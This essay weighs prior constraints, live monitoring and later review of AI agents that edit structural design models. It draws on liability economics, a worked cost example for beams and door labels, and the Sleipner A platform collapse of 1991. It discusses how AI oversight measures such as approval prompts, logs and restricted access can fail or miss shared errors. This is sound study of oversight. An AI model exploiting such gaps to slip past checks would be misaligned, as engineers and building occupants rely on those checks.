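# When to check AI in engineering design software: before it acts, while it works, or afterwards

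## What can be checked, and when, as a design becomes a building

Architects and engineers use engineering design software to draw, model, calculate and document what they intend to build. Steel fabricators, contractors and building officials all work from its output, so a wrong number can lead to a weak beam in the finished building. Until recently, a person, or a script that a person had written, made every entry. AI systems built on language models can now read and change digital design models. Engineers have long had to choose whether to prevent mistakes by setting limits beforehand, watching the work as it happens or examining the results later, and these AI systems make that choice more important.

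"Safety" here means that the structure does not harm people. Building law uses the word this way, as in the phrase "the general safety and welfare of the occupants and the public" in a state building rule published by the Iowa Legislature (2025). Software companies often mean something else when they write about trust. When Autodesk announced an AI assistant for its design program Revit in April 2026, the part about trust dealt with customer privacy, intellectual property and the use of chat data for training. Those are real concerns, but an assistant could keep every file confidential and still make a beam too small. Structural safety also differs from an AI model's general conduct, such as whether it is honest or refuses harmful requests, because an honest model can still misread a load.

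### The software and the agent

Building information modelling (BIM) means designing a building as a shared database of objects such as walls and beams. A beam, for example, is a record of its length, cross-section, steel grade and position. The program generates drawings and schedules from these records, so changing a beam's record updates every drawing that shows it.

The record alone does not tell anyone whether the beam is strong enough. For that, engineers use a solver, a conventional program that computes an engineering result by fixed rules. Many structural solvers perform finite element analysis: they divide the structure into many small pieces, describe how each piece moves under force, and combine the pieces into one large set of equations, in the simplest case

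K u = f

where f lists the loads, K holds the stiffness of all the connected pieces, and u is the list of movements to find. From the movements the solver works out the force inside every piece.

A single beam needs only one line of arithmetic. Take an invented floor beam, 9 metres long, resting on a column at each end and carrying 30 kilonewtons on every metre (roughly three tonnes). The largest bending moment, which does much to decide how heavy the beam must be, is

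M = wL²/8 = 30 × 9² / 8 ≈ 304 kilonewton-metres.

Now suppose someone enters 20 instead of 30. The solver works correctly and returns 202.5, two thirds of the right figure. Safety margins aside, a beam sized to that result will have two thirds of the strength it needs, yet the drawings will all agree with the calculations.

The "someone" may now be an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools. The *AI Agent Standards Initiative* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes agents as "capable of autonomous actions". For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers about supervising agents, excluding AI that only auto-completes code. The same distinction applies in design work, where a chatbot can explain how to size a beam without changing the design model,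 while an agent opens the model and resizes the beam.

To do so, the agent needs a connection to the design program. One common route is MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open standard through which an AI model calls the functions of another program. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that a developer exposes data through an MCP server and an AI application connects to that server. A server for a design program might offer one function that lists the beams on a floor and another that changes a beam's load. The AI model chooses the function and fills in the values, and the program executes the call. The connection transmits a wrong value as readily as a correct one. Autodesk's assistant uses MCP to query and modify Revit models.

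### One beam, from model to occupied building

While the beam exists only in the model, the mistake is cheap. Someone corrects the load, runs the solver again and picks a heavier section. The next product is usually a set of drawings. The trade journalist Martyn Day, in *The agentic future of BIM*, observes that planning authorities, building control and site trades still treat the 2D drawing as the legal record. This step can add errors of its own: AISC (2022), in a guide to reviewing steel models, warns that flattening a 3D design into drawings creates an opportunity for mistakes and misreadings. (AISC is the American Institute of Steel Construction.)

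Then an engineer seals the documents. AISC's *Code of Standard Practice for Steel Buildings and Bridges* (2022), which sets out the US trade rules for structural steel, defines the structural engineer of record as the licensed professional who does this. The seal indicates that he or she performed or supervised the analysis and design, a duty close to what licensing law calls responsible charge. Some projects add an independent review, in which someone who did not produce the design checks the finished version before construction. The local building department also reviews the plans before construction and issues a permit, according to the International Code Council (ICC), which writes model building codes.

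The mistake becomes expensive once the owner marks the documents "released for construction", because the fabricator may then order steel based on the 20 and start on detailed shop drawings. According to the commentary in AISC's code, the essential elements of the design should be "frozen" at that point, and the fabricator may not be able to return job-specific steel for full credit. On fast-moving projects, the owner may release the structural documents while the architectural and mechanical designs are still unfinished, and a release for ordering material counts as a release for construction.

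Before cutting the steel, the fabricator sends the shop drawings to the designer for one more check. The designer has 14 days by default to return them, and fabrication can start once the designer approves them. Approval confirms that the fabricator read the contract documents correctly and that the designer reviewed the connection details, but it does not require anyone to reconsider the floor load. The fabricator must report any discrepancy it comes across, but the code explicitly does not make it responsible for finding them. Here there are none to find, because the drawings and the calculation agree.

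On site, inspectors control when work can proceed. One city code, hosted by American Legal Publishing, forbids work beyond each inspection point without written approval, and forbids anyone to cover the structural frame before the building official has approved it. The City of Missoula's *IBC 1704 Special Inspection Procedures* require a final report of special inspections before a building can get its certificate of occupancy. According to the State of New Jersey, that certificate verifies that the work authorized by the permit complies with the state's construction code. These checks are good at finding a missing bolt or the wrong piece of steel, but an inspector who compares the invented beam with its approved drawing will find that they match. If someone notices the load at this stage, crews have to strengthen the beam or remove it along with whatever rests on it. *Economic Analysis of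 Design Errors in BIM-Based High-Rise Construction Projects* (2018), a case study of one high-rise project, puts errors that may lead to demolition and rework in a separate category.

After people move in, engineers can still strengthen a weak beam that they know about. What nobody can reverse is an injury.

This path differs from most situations that writers on AI agents discuss. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that the need for live detection depends on an action's stakes, whether it can be undone, and what the agent's architecture enables it to do. Its examples of irreversible actions include starting a financial transaction and overwriting data. When an agent resizes a beam, the stakes are very high, but a person can undo the change in seconds if someone kept the earlier version of the model. The irreversible acts come later, when other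 people order and cut the materials, erect the structure, cover it and occupy the building. This leaves a gap, often weeks long, in which to check the design, although early release shortens it. Day expects solvers that recalculate a structure continuously to break down the traditional design stages altogether, and much of the checking now takes place in the pauses between those stages.

### Before, during and after

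A prior constraint is a limit set before the AI acts. It can be read-only access, a server that offers no function for changing loads, or a requirement for tool qualification, which is evidence, gathered before use, that a software tool can be relied on for a stated purpose. Live monitoring means watching work in progress, through a person, a program or an instrument on site, with the power to stop it. With agents, this is often an approval prompt, a request that a person allow one action before the AI carries it out. Later review examines the finished work or a log, the stored record of what a system or person did.

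| Point on the beam's path | Prior constraint | Live monitoring | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent edits the model | Read-only access, or a short list of permitted functions | Approval prompt, or a program that blocks a change | Comparison of old and new model; log |
| A solver computes the forces | Tool qualification | Warnings during the run | Hand calculation; independent review |
| Crews make and erect the steel | Permit; release for construction | Site inspection; instruments | Final inspection report |
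| People use the building | Posted limit on floor load | Sensors that trigger an evacuation | Survey, or investigation of a failure |

Research on AI oversight divides it in much the same way. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed set controls in advance, planned with the agent, watched it run and reviewed its output. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) names post-hoc auditing, real-time monitoring and steering as the key practices.

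Sources disagree about how much to rely on checks made while the agent works. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's run into specification, action and inspection. It argues that human control has to move towards the first and the last, because a supervisor's attention drifts and approving every step gives up the benefit of delegating. The argument is philosophical and not based on measurement, and its running example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour. A sent email can't be taken back, but an edited beam isn't built until the design is released, so inspection afterwards should be more useful in design than in the email example. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues for live intervention where an action is irreversible, and for confirmation prompts before high-impact actions. For the beam, that argument supports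 a hard stop at release for construction much more than a prompt at every edit.

Checking a design "afterwards" can mean two things. It can mean after the AI has acted but before anyone builds anything, so an independent review of the drawings comes after the AI's work but before the fabricator's. It can also mean after the structure has been built, or has failed. The Get It Right Initiative, a British group that works to reduce construction errors, draws a similar line by not counting an error as a defect if someone resolves it before handover. Review before construction can protect the people who will use the building, but review after construction protects them only if it finds the weakness before the structure fails. Otherwise it serves to settle responsibility and protect people in other buildings.

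Before construction, a reviewer can use a log to trace the 20 to the step at which it entered the model. Years later, an investigator could use the same log to find out whether a person or an agent typed the number. AISC's code already requires a historic record of changes when a designer revises a digital model. Logs from many projects may also reveal a pattern that no single review would show. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes this kind of slower, "systemic" oversight alongside real-time correction of single outputs.

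### Checking the tool, the process or the outcome

The timing of a check does not determine what it examines. A tool check examines whether the solver or agent performs reliably on this kind of task in general. A process check examines how this particular result was reached, including where the 20 came from and who decided on it. An outcome check examines the result itself, in this case whether the beam can carry the floor.

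The solver in the example would pass any fair check of the tool. A process check would find the mistake if the reviewer followed the load back to its source. An outcome check would find it too, but only if the reviewer worked out the load afresh from the purpose of the room. Even an independent reviewer would get 202.5 again by rerunning the analysis on the data in the model.

Agents can also produce right outputs for wrong reasons, as in earlier research cited by Dhanorkar and colleagues. For example, an agent might copy the section of a neighbouring beam that happens to be heavy enough. An outcome check would correctly pass this beam, but the agent could use the same method on the next one, where the neighbour carries a lighter floor, and choose a section that is too light.

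When an engineer watches an agent work through sixty beams and clicks "approve", the approval usually relies on an earlier check of the tool or a later check of the outcome. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in the values passed to a function. "Resize the level 2 beams for the new floor load" looks fine as a plan, and even a prompt that displays the value 20 helps only an engineer who already knows it should be 30. The engineer may have found, through formal or informal checks, that the agent does such tasks well or lacks the access to do much damage. Or the engineer may expect someone to check the beams before the design is sealed. Some of the interviewed developers relied on later checks, treating test results as guarantees that the agent's code was correct. The study's 17 interviews, 12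 of them at one company, show that this habit exists but give little evidence of how common it is.

Relying on another check is reasonable, and engineers trust their calculators on the same basis. It goes wrong when the other check never took place or covered something else. The 1981 walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City followed this pattern, though no AI was involved. *Preventing Structural Failures Through Improved Communication of Design Intent*, an article by the law firm Stites & Harbison, recounts that the shop drawing showed a changed connection for the steel rods that held up the walkways. The engineer of record approved the drawing, and the fabricator relied on that approval and made the steel. The connection could not support the crowd at an event held after the hotel opened.

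## The economics of preventing errors or answering for them later

Checks cost money, and the party that pays for a check is often not the one harmed if it is skipped. Economists who study accidents treat this problem as a choice between two legal tools. Safety regulation sets requirements in advance, such as a building code or a compulsory plan review. Liability makes whoever caused an accident pay for the harm afterward. The negligence rule, which usually applies to professionals such as engineers, makes them pay only if a court finds they took too little care.

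Liability follows harm, but the prospect of it can change behaviour long beforehand. A design firm that expects to pay damages if a structure collapses has a reason to buy an independent review now, even if no design code requires one. It is hard to know when that expectation is strong enough to rely on and when the check has to be compulsory.

### Shavell's four factors

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in The Journal of Legal Studies in 1984), which later work still builds on. He considered four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might never face a suit, and what each system costs to run. He judged that practice roughly follows these factors, since typical accidents fall mainly under liability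 while serious hazards to health or the environment face direct regulation.

Liability usually makes better use of knowledge than regulation does, because it leaves the decision with the people who know the particular case. A design firm knows its spans, its loads and how rushed the job was, which a regulator writing one rule for every building does not. The software vendor may be the only one of the three that knows how often its agent picks a wrong value across thousands of projects, while the building's occupants know almost nothing about its structure.

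Writers on AI often cite this factor. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that prescriptive rules require policymakers to identify the right precautions early, which is hard while best practice is still developing, whereas courts decide later on a fuller record. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that some harms from AI appear only once people use a system in the real world, so advance rules cannot reliably anticipate them. The argument is weaker for structures than for AI in general, because undersized beams are an old problem and a regulator can require someone to check for them without foreseeing how the agent will go wrong.

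Liability is a weaker incentive, however, when a firm can't pay for all the harm it causes. A firm with $2 million can lose at most $2 million, so a $20 million collapse gives it no more reason for care than a $2 million one. Small practices can be in this position because some of them design large buildings. Insurance raises the sum available to victims, but it can also make the insured firm less careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which is about developers of the most advanced AI, notes that this problem is typically greater when a policy covers harm to other people, since someone who might get hurt personally has a reason for care that no policy removes. Software vendors also differ in their ability to pay, and a large company could cover a collapse that would bankrupt a start-up.

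Money does not make up for an occupant's death. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that when compensation is only partial, as with death or serious injury, negligence liability alone is inefficient, and combining it with regulation may be best. The model assumes that victims can affect their own exposure to the risk, which is unlikely to hold for occupants who don't know that a floor is weak.

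The chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on how easily someone can trace the harm. Pollution that causes an illness decades later is hard to trace. A design firm is easier to find than most polluters, because a collapsed floor has a known location and sealed drawings. The firm may still escape, because a weak beam may stand for years until a crowd arrives, and by then the firm may have closed or the period for suing may have run out. The vendor has a better chance of escaping, since a court would first have to work out whether the engineer or the agent entered the value of 20. A log that records who entered each value can encourage care even if nobody ever uses it to catch an error, because both parties know that an error could be traced to them.

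Legal writers disagree about how much new law this requires. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* interprets recent European reforms as recognition of a structural gap in liability for AI. A commentary in Lawfare argues that AI agents resemble traditional products more than people assume, and that existing negligence and product liability law can handle them with targeted adjustments.

The last factor, running costs, favours liability again. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, illustrates this with restaurant sprinklers. A $2,000 sprinkler system cuts the risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%, and verifying that a restaurant has one costs $500. A regulator who checks every restaurant spends $500 on each. A court checks only after a fire, so once restaurants have installed sprinklers, the expected cost is 1% of $500, or $5 per restaurant.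 Checking fewer cases also lets courts examine each one more thoroughly. Investigators can spend months on one collapsed building, but no building department could do that for every permit.

The sprinkler result assumes that the owner can pay and that a suit always follows. Shavell drops both assumptions when he turns to policy, and concludes that society should generally use the two tools together.

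### Why rules and liability work better together

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) gives the reasoning in mathematical form. Let x be what a party spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. Society does best when each party minimises

x + p(x)·h.

A party that faces only liability minimises something smaller:

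x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

where q is the chance that victims sue and y is everything the party owns. If q is below 1 or y is below h, the party spends too little on care. A regulator avoids that problem but has another one. Unable to see each party's h, the regulator must set one standard for the average, which asks too much of the designer of a garden shed and too little of the designer of a stadium roof.

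When a standard and liability apply together, the standard requires care from those whom liability alone would leave careless, and liability gives the stadium designer a reason to do more than the standard requires. The regulator can then set the standard lower than it would without liability. This works only while liability still influences how much care people take. If they can pay very little in damages or are rarely sued, the best standard is the same as it would be without liability.

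Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a reason for combining regulation with liability that holds even if every injurer is solvent and every victim sues, which is that nobody knows exactly how much care a court will demand. In the working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) describe a firm that chooses its level of care, x, to minimise C(x) + A(x)·R(x), where C is the cost of care, A the expected cost of accidents and R the chance that a court will find x too low. Extra care helps the firm by reducing both accidents and the chance of a finding of negligence.

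The second benefit depends on how clear the standard is. If the firm knows the standard almost exactly, a little extra care ensures that it complies, and it tends to overspend. If the standard is very uncertain, extra care hardly changes the firm's chance of meeting it, and the firm underspends. The working paper used car accidents as its example of a clear standard and genetic engineering, which was then new, as its example of an unclear one. A compulsory minimum raises care in both situations, so it helps where firms underspend and does harm where they already overspend. Kolstad and colleagues show that, where a minimum helps, it should be below the ideal level of care, because liability leads firms to take the rest. Their proof had a gap, which Ewerhart and Schmitz closed in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1998) by adding one mild assumption.

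The care that courts would expect from someone supervising an AI agent seems uncertain, much as it was for genetic engineering in 1987 and unlike the care expected of drivers. If an agent resizes sixty beams, an engineer can only guess how many a court would expect someone to recheck. If the theory is right, a modest compulsory minimum, such as an independent check of any structural member that an agent has changed, would suit this situation better than a detailed code of ideal practice.

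### Designer or vendor?

Neither of those papers covers a tool that makes its own suggestions. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) ask whether the user or the developer of such a tool should pay when it goes wrong, using architects and engineers among their examples. In their model, an AI system makes a recommendation about a risky project, and a professional then decides whether to go ahead. The professional can pay to double-check, which might reveal, for example, that a proposed bridge is too low for the ships beneath it. The developer can invest in accuracy, but the professional cannot observe how much.

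If the professional is liable, they check exactly when checking is worthwhile for society. But the developer then invests nothing in accuracy, because it bears no losses and cannot charge more for accuracy that buyers cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, though less than it should, and the professional may stop checking. Holding the professional liable can be better while human checking is essential, but once the AI is accurate enough that checking is no longer worthwhile, it is better to hold the developer liable.

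With the values De Chiara and colleagues chose for one illustration, their formulas imply that a liable professional double-checks the AI when its accuracy is between about 14% and 89%, abandons the project below that range, and proceeds without checking above it. Accuracy here means the chance that the AI works from sound information; otherwise its answer is a coin toss. The illustration sets the harm at only five times the gain from the project. A collapse would be far worse, and greater harm moves the upper limit closer to 100%.

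Better human checking can also make the AI less accurate. When a liable developer expects its customers to catch 80% of the AI's unsound answers, its incentive to improve accuracy is a fifth of what it would be if nobody checked. Public information about the AI's accuracy would solve much of this problem, because buyers would then pay for accuracy, and holding only users liable would give the best result.

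In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) reaches a related conclusion about an AI provider that sells to several competing firms. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and the provider may invest too little in safety because its fees return only part of the benefit. A minimum safety level raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market. The model covers only lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, so it applies better to a mislabelled door than to a floor collapse.

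### A worked example: beams and door labels

Suppose now that one party bears all the costs and simply wants the cheapest arrangement. For a single job,

expected cost = c + p[d·r + (1−d)·L]

where c is the cost of checking, p the chance of a dangerous error, d the share of errors that the check catches, r the cost of repairing a caught error, and L the loss from a missed one.

All the figures that follow are invented. An agent resizes the beams of a building, with a 0.1% chance of a dangerous error and a loss of $20 million if nobody catches it. With no check at all, the expected cost is 0.001 × $20 million, or $20,000. For an independent review that costs $3,000, catches 90% of errors and leaves repairs of $5,000, the sum is

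3,000 + 0.001 × [0.9 × 5,000 + 0.1 × 20,000,000] ≈ $5,005.

A prior constraint lowers p, the chance of an error, rather than d. Here a $500 restriction on what the agent may change cuts p from 0.1% to 0.02%.

The same agent also writes door labels. Errors are much more common there, at 5%, but a missed one costs only $2,000 and a caught one $200, no matter when someone catches it. To keep the comparison simple, each check costs the same and catches the same share of errors as before, and the constraint again removes four fifths of them.

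| Check | Cost of checking | Share caught | Repair cost, beams | Expected cost, beams | Expected cost, door labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | – | $20,000 | $100 |
| Approval prompts | $1,500 | 40% | $200 | $13,500 | $1,564 |
| Independent review | $3,000 | 90% | $5,000 | $5,005 | $3,019 |
| Log alone | $50 | 30% | $2 million | $14,650 | $123 |
| Constraint | $500 | 0% | – | $4,500 | $520 |
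| Constraint and review | $3,500 | 90% | $5,000 | $3,901 | $3,504 |

For the beams, the constraint with a review is cheapest. For the door labels, the log is the cheapest of the checks, but doing nothing is cheaper still. Rearranging the formula shows why. A check pays for itself only if

c < p·d·(L − r).

The log saves $27 on door labels (0.05 × 0.3 × $1,800) but costs $50. Even a check that caught every wrong label would save no more than $90. If the firm keeps a log for the beams anyway, including the labels costs nothing extra, and the expected cost falls to $73.

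The ranking changes because the amount at stake, p times L, differs between the two examples. Wrong labels are fifty times as likely as dangerous beams, but each costs one ten-thousandth as much, so the amount at stake is $100 for the labels and $20,000 for the beams. The ranking also depends on L within the beam example, where the constraint alone beats the review alone until L reaches about $25 million. Above that, the review alone is better because the errors that the constraint lets through outweigh the review's higher price.

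The share of errors found affects the expected cost much more than the timing does, as long as someone finds them before the floor fails. Repairing an error found in the log costs $2 million because someone reads the log only after the steel is up. If an engineer read it before construction and the repair cost fell to $5,000, the expected cost would drop only from $14,650 to about $14,050. Most of the cost comes from the 70% of errors that the log doesn't show.

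The value of each check also depends on which others are in place. The log is a poor safeguard alone, but adding it to the constraint and the review is worthwhile because it costs $50 and saves about $108. Adding approval prompts to the same pair costs $1,500 and saves about $160. That result depends on the invented 40%, and how much people really catch at a prompt has to be measured.

A real design firm would set L at the loss it expects to bear itself, not at society's figure. Suppose that its assets and insurance come to $2 million and that there is a 50% chance that nobody sues it. Its own expected loss from a missed error is then $1 million. Skipping all checks would cost this firm $1,000, and an independent review would cost it about $3,105. It therefore correctly calculates that it is better off without the review, even though the review would have cut the total cost from $20,000 to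 $5,005. This gap between the firm's costs and the total is Shavell's case for making the review compulsory.

### When two checks miss the same error

The figure of $3,901 for the constraint and the review together assumes that the reviewer catches 90% of the errors that get past the constraint, the same share as for errors in general. The reviewer may catch fewer, because the constraint has already removed the more obvious ones. Suppose the constraint rejects loads outside the normal range. It will stop a load of 2 or 300, but not a 20 that should have been 30, because 20 looks reasonable, and a reviewer may accept it for the same reason.

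If the reviewer catches only half of the errors that remain, the expected cost of the pair rises to

3,500 + 0.0002 × [0.5 × 5,000 + 0.5 × 20,000,000] ≈ $5,501.

That is worse than either check alone. With these figures, the review is worth adding to the constraint only if it catches at least three quarters of the errors the constraint lets through.

The chance that two checks both miss an error is the chance that the first misses it multiplied by the chance that the second misses it given that the first has. People often multiply the two overall miss rates instead, which makes two checks that each miss 10% of errors appear to miss only 1% together. If both checks take the floor load from the same design model, they may miss the same 10%, and the second then adds cost without catching any more errors. The same may happen when a second agent is built on the same language model as the first,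 or when an engineer reruns the solver on the first agent's data.

A similar problem affects p. The formula treats each job separately, but one faulty update to a widely used agent could put the same error into hundreds of buildings in the same month. The average cost per job would not change, but a vendor or insurer that could easily pay for one collapse might not be able to pay for ten with the same cause.

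To do better, a firm has to buy a check that fails in different circumstances. A reviewer who works out the load from the room's purpose, without opening the agent's model, might charge $3,500 instead of $3,000. If that brings the share of remaining errors caught back to 90%, the expected cost falls from $5,501 to about $4,401.

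## The Sleipner A platform, 1991: a wrong analysis that a simple check could have caught

Two checks that rely on the same model can miss the same error. In 1991 a Norwegian builder lost the entire concrete base of Sleipner A, a North Sea gas platform, in this way. The engineers used a conventional solver, not AI. They gave it a poor model of the structure, then designed the steel reinforcement from its results.

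### Eighteen minutes in the fjord

The base was a Condeep, a hollow concrete structure that floats while crews build it and later stands on the seabed, held in place by its own weight. Norwegian Contractors had already built eleven when it took on this one for Statoil, the state oil company. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004), which draws on internal company reports and interviews with the engineers, describes the project as a moderate assignment by the firm's standards.

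The platform's concrete base stood 110 metres high and consisted of 24 large cells packed together, four of which continued upwards as shafts to carry the deck. Where three cells met, their walls enclosed a small triangular space called a tricell. The 32 tricells were open at the top, so seawater filled them once the tops of the cells went under. If a neighbouring cell or shaft held no water to push back, the wall between it and the tricell had to carry the full pressure.

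That pressure depends on the head, the height of water above a point. A Condeep faces its greatest pressure before it reaches the gas field, when the deck is fitted. Crews sink the base until it is almost submerged, float the deck over it, and pump water out so that the base rises and lifts the deck. At its lowest, the base is about 20 metres deeper than it will be in service, according to *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000).

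On 23 August 1991 a crew was lowering the base into Gandsfjorden, near Stavanger, to prepare for this operation. At 05:49 they heard a loud bang from inside. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), almost 1,000 tonnes of water a minute poured into one shaft, far more than the pumps could handle. All 22 people on board got off unhurt in the 18 minutes before the base sank. It imploded on the way down and left only rubble.

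Collins and colleagues value the structure at $180 million and the total loss at about $700 million. Lindberg, in *Sleipner A GBS*, reports that insurers paid out 2.3 billion kroner, and that they and other parties then recovered only 340 million in a settlement with the builder and its owner, Aker, with no admission of liability. The subcontractors faced no claim because lawyers had decided early to pursue only the main contractor.

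### How the mesh hid the force

*STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reports that Statoil's investigators considered 24 other possible causes before they attributed the loss to a tricell wall. The computer analysis had given only 53% of the correct shear force in that wall. Shear force tends to slide one slice of a wall past the next. In a wall under water pressure, it is greatest at the two ends, where the wall meets its supports.

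The trouble began when the engineers analysed the whole structure at once, using the finite element program NASTRAN and about 23,000 elements. This left only a handful of elements for each wall, and computing time was too expensive to add many more. With a mesh this coarse, engineers normally build separate, finer models of the important regions, according to *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a re-analysis from NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation.

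A design change then made the mesh even coarser. The team had thinned the walls to save weight, which left the tricell walls too long for their thickness. Someone suggested filling the sharp corners of each tricell with a triangle of concrete, which shortened the walls at little cost. Wackers reports that colleagues thought this a smart solution. In the model, however, it cut the elements along each wall from six to four. Some of the tricell elements were also skewed, with corners 13 or 26 degrees off a right angle.

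Skewed elements matter because the program calculates stress at sampling points inside each element, and the engineer has to work out the value at the end of the wall from those. NAFEMS shows that the shear at the sampling point equals the true average across the wall in a rectangular element of a simple type, but not in a skewed one. When NAFEMS distorted its elements in much the same way as the original ones, the shear was 48% wrong at the sampling point, and 62% wrong if an engineer took it as the value at the wall's end. This was a simplified two-dimensional model, so it shows how such an error arises but does not independently confirm Statoil's figure.

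In the last step, the analysts extended the results from the sampling points to the end of the wall. Under even pressure, shear rises in a straight line from zero at the middle of the wall to its maximum at the end. According to *The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform* (Barry, 2013), a student paper based on earlier accounts, the analysts fitted a parabola instead of a straight line, and this was a main cause of the error.

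Statoil's 53% means the calculated shear force was 47% too low. NAFEMS puts the underestimate at 45% and Wackers at 43%. On any of these figures, the real force was at least 1.75 times the calculated one.

### Steel in the wrong places

Concrete is weak in shear unless steel runs through its thickness. The tricell walls had stirrups for this purpose, thin bars that tie the two faces of a wall together. The calculated shear was so low that the designers ended the stirrups partway up the wall, just below where it later failed.

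The corners of the tricells had a second weakness. An earlier platform, Statfjord A, had cracked at these corners in the 1970s, and the builder had since placed bars shaped like bicycle handlebars across them to stop cracks from spreading. The builder had an unused batch of straight bars with a steel plate at each end, and it asked to use those for Sleipner A instead. The engineering firm Olav Olsen, which designed the reinforcement, checked the idea and agreed. The straight bars were about a metre long, and the crack ran around their ends. SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that advised Statoil's investigators, concluded that the analysis error and this poorly anchored steel together caused the wall to fail.

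Olav Olsen later hired Collins and Vecchio, both professors at the University of Toronto, to study the failure. Their first computer run, on a model that included the cracking of the concrete and the actual steel, predicted failure at a head of 62 metres, and the real wall had failed at an estimated 65 metres. They knew the answer in advance and their client had a stake in the result, but full-scale tests of wall sections also confirmed the cause.

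Further runs showed that the wall would have withstood about 20 metres more if either the stirrups had continued upwards or the straight bars had been half a metre longer. With either change, the base would probably have survived deck mating, which required the wall to resist 70 metres, but it would still have lacked the intended safety factor of 1.5, which required the wall to resist 105 metres.

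The designers had also overestimated the wall's strength. Their method came from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code. According to Collins and colleagues, it predicted failure at 120 metres, almost twice the real figure.

### The check on one line

An engineer can find the shear in a tricell wall without a computer. The water pushes evenly along the wall, and the two ends share the load equally. With p for the pressure and L for the length of the wall between its supports, the shear at each end is

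V = pL/2.

The simplified wall that NAFEMS used is 5 metres long. At a head of 65 metres, the pressure is about 650 kilonewtons per square metre, so

V = 650 × 5 / 2 ≈ 1,625 kilonewtons

for every metre of the wall's height. An analysis that returned 53% of the correct value would have shown about 860. Nobody needs to know anything about skewed elements to see that one of these numbers must be wrong.

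This is an outcome check, and it works because it does not depend on the mesh. NAFEMS points out that symmetry and statics determine the shear exactly, whatever the stiffness of the joint. The bending moment and the force along the wall depend on that stiffness, but hand estimates of them are good enough for design. NAFEMS concludes that the tricell did not need a finite element analysis.

As with the invented floor beam, rerunning the solver would only have reproduced the error, and tool qualification might not have caught it either. NASTRAN solved the equations it was given, but the mesh was faulty and the engineers used the stresses incorrectly. These checks have the same limit when an AI agent builds the analysis model for a reliable solver.

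The hand calculation is also limited, because it gives the force on the wall but not the wall's strength. Assuming that the 120-metre estimate already used the correct shear, an engineer with the right force and the code's formula would still have passed the wall, since 120 is more than 105. Statoil's team likewise concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis. A hand check would have exposed an analysis that was wrong by almost a factor of two and given engineers a very good reason to examine the wall more closely, but they would still have had to carry out that examination.

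### Was it obvious only in hindsight?

A professor in Trondheim told Wackers that any second-year student with a slide rule would have noticed the problem. Wackers disagrees, and goes so far as to argue that the design work contained no error. On this view, the engineers broke no rule, and investigators constructed the "error" later, when they already knew which structure had sunk. Wackers adds that Statoil and the builder both had an interest in finding a local fault, because they wanted to rebuild quickly from the same design. (Wackers's own sources include a report in which the design team defended itself.)

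The record of quality assurance, the formal system for preventing and finding mistakes, supports part of this argument. Norwegian petroleum regulations required an independent engineering consultant to take part. Statoil hired Veritec, but only to verify documents that Statoil selected, one work order at a time. After oil prices collapsed in 1986, Statoil wanted its own staff to spend fewer hours on review than they had on earlier platforms, so it relied more on the builder's in-house procedures.

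Even so, Veritec noticed the irregular elements and warned that they might make the results inaccurate. In response, the design team had two consultants check every skewed element in the model. The team's NASTRAN handbook put the limit for good results at 45 degrees, well above 13 or 26 degrees. Engineers had also approved similar elements on Gullfaks C, an earlier and much larger platform. The consultants proposed corrections in some places, such as the domes on top of the cells, but the team left the tricells unchanged.

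So the reviewers examined the feature that caused the error and accepted it, on grounds that were weaker than they looked. The 45-degree limit concerned angles, whereas Veritec was worried about long, narrow shapes. The precedent from Gullfaks C came from the domes, not the tricell walls. The Gullfaks tricells also had closed tops, with pipes that let the crew lower the water pressure inside, while those on Sleipner A had only an open hole. Above all, this was a process check. The reviewers considered whether the mesh followed accepted practice, but nobody compared the resulting shear with the load on the wall.

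The design process did include some checking by hand. The software tested several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of loads and identified the critical ones, which engineers could check manually. But it underestimated the force and overestimated the strength at the ends of the tricell walls, so it left them off the list that guided the manual checks.

Wackers is right that choosing one spot among thousands is much easier after it has failed. But there were already good reasons to check the tricells. Cracks in Statfjord A had shown that their corners were vulnerable, Veritec had questioned the mesh, and a few calculations would have covered many similar walls. Engineers had also designed the first Condeeps by hand some 20 years earlier, so the method was familiar. The design team could not have known that this mesh would underestimate the shear by almost half, but they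 did not need to know that to check the walls by hand. The claim that there was no error is true only if "error" means breaking a written rule. SINTEF's report on quality assurance, which Wackers quotes, found that the formal requirements matched common practice but that the companies had not followed them through adequately, especially in the design reviews.

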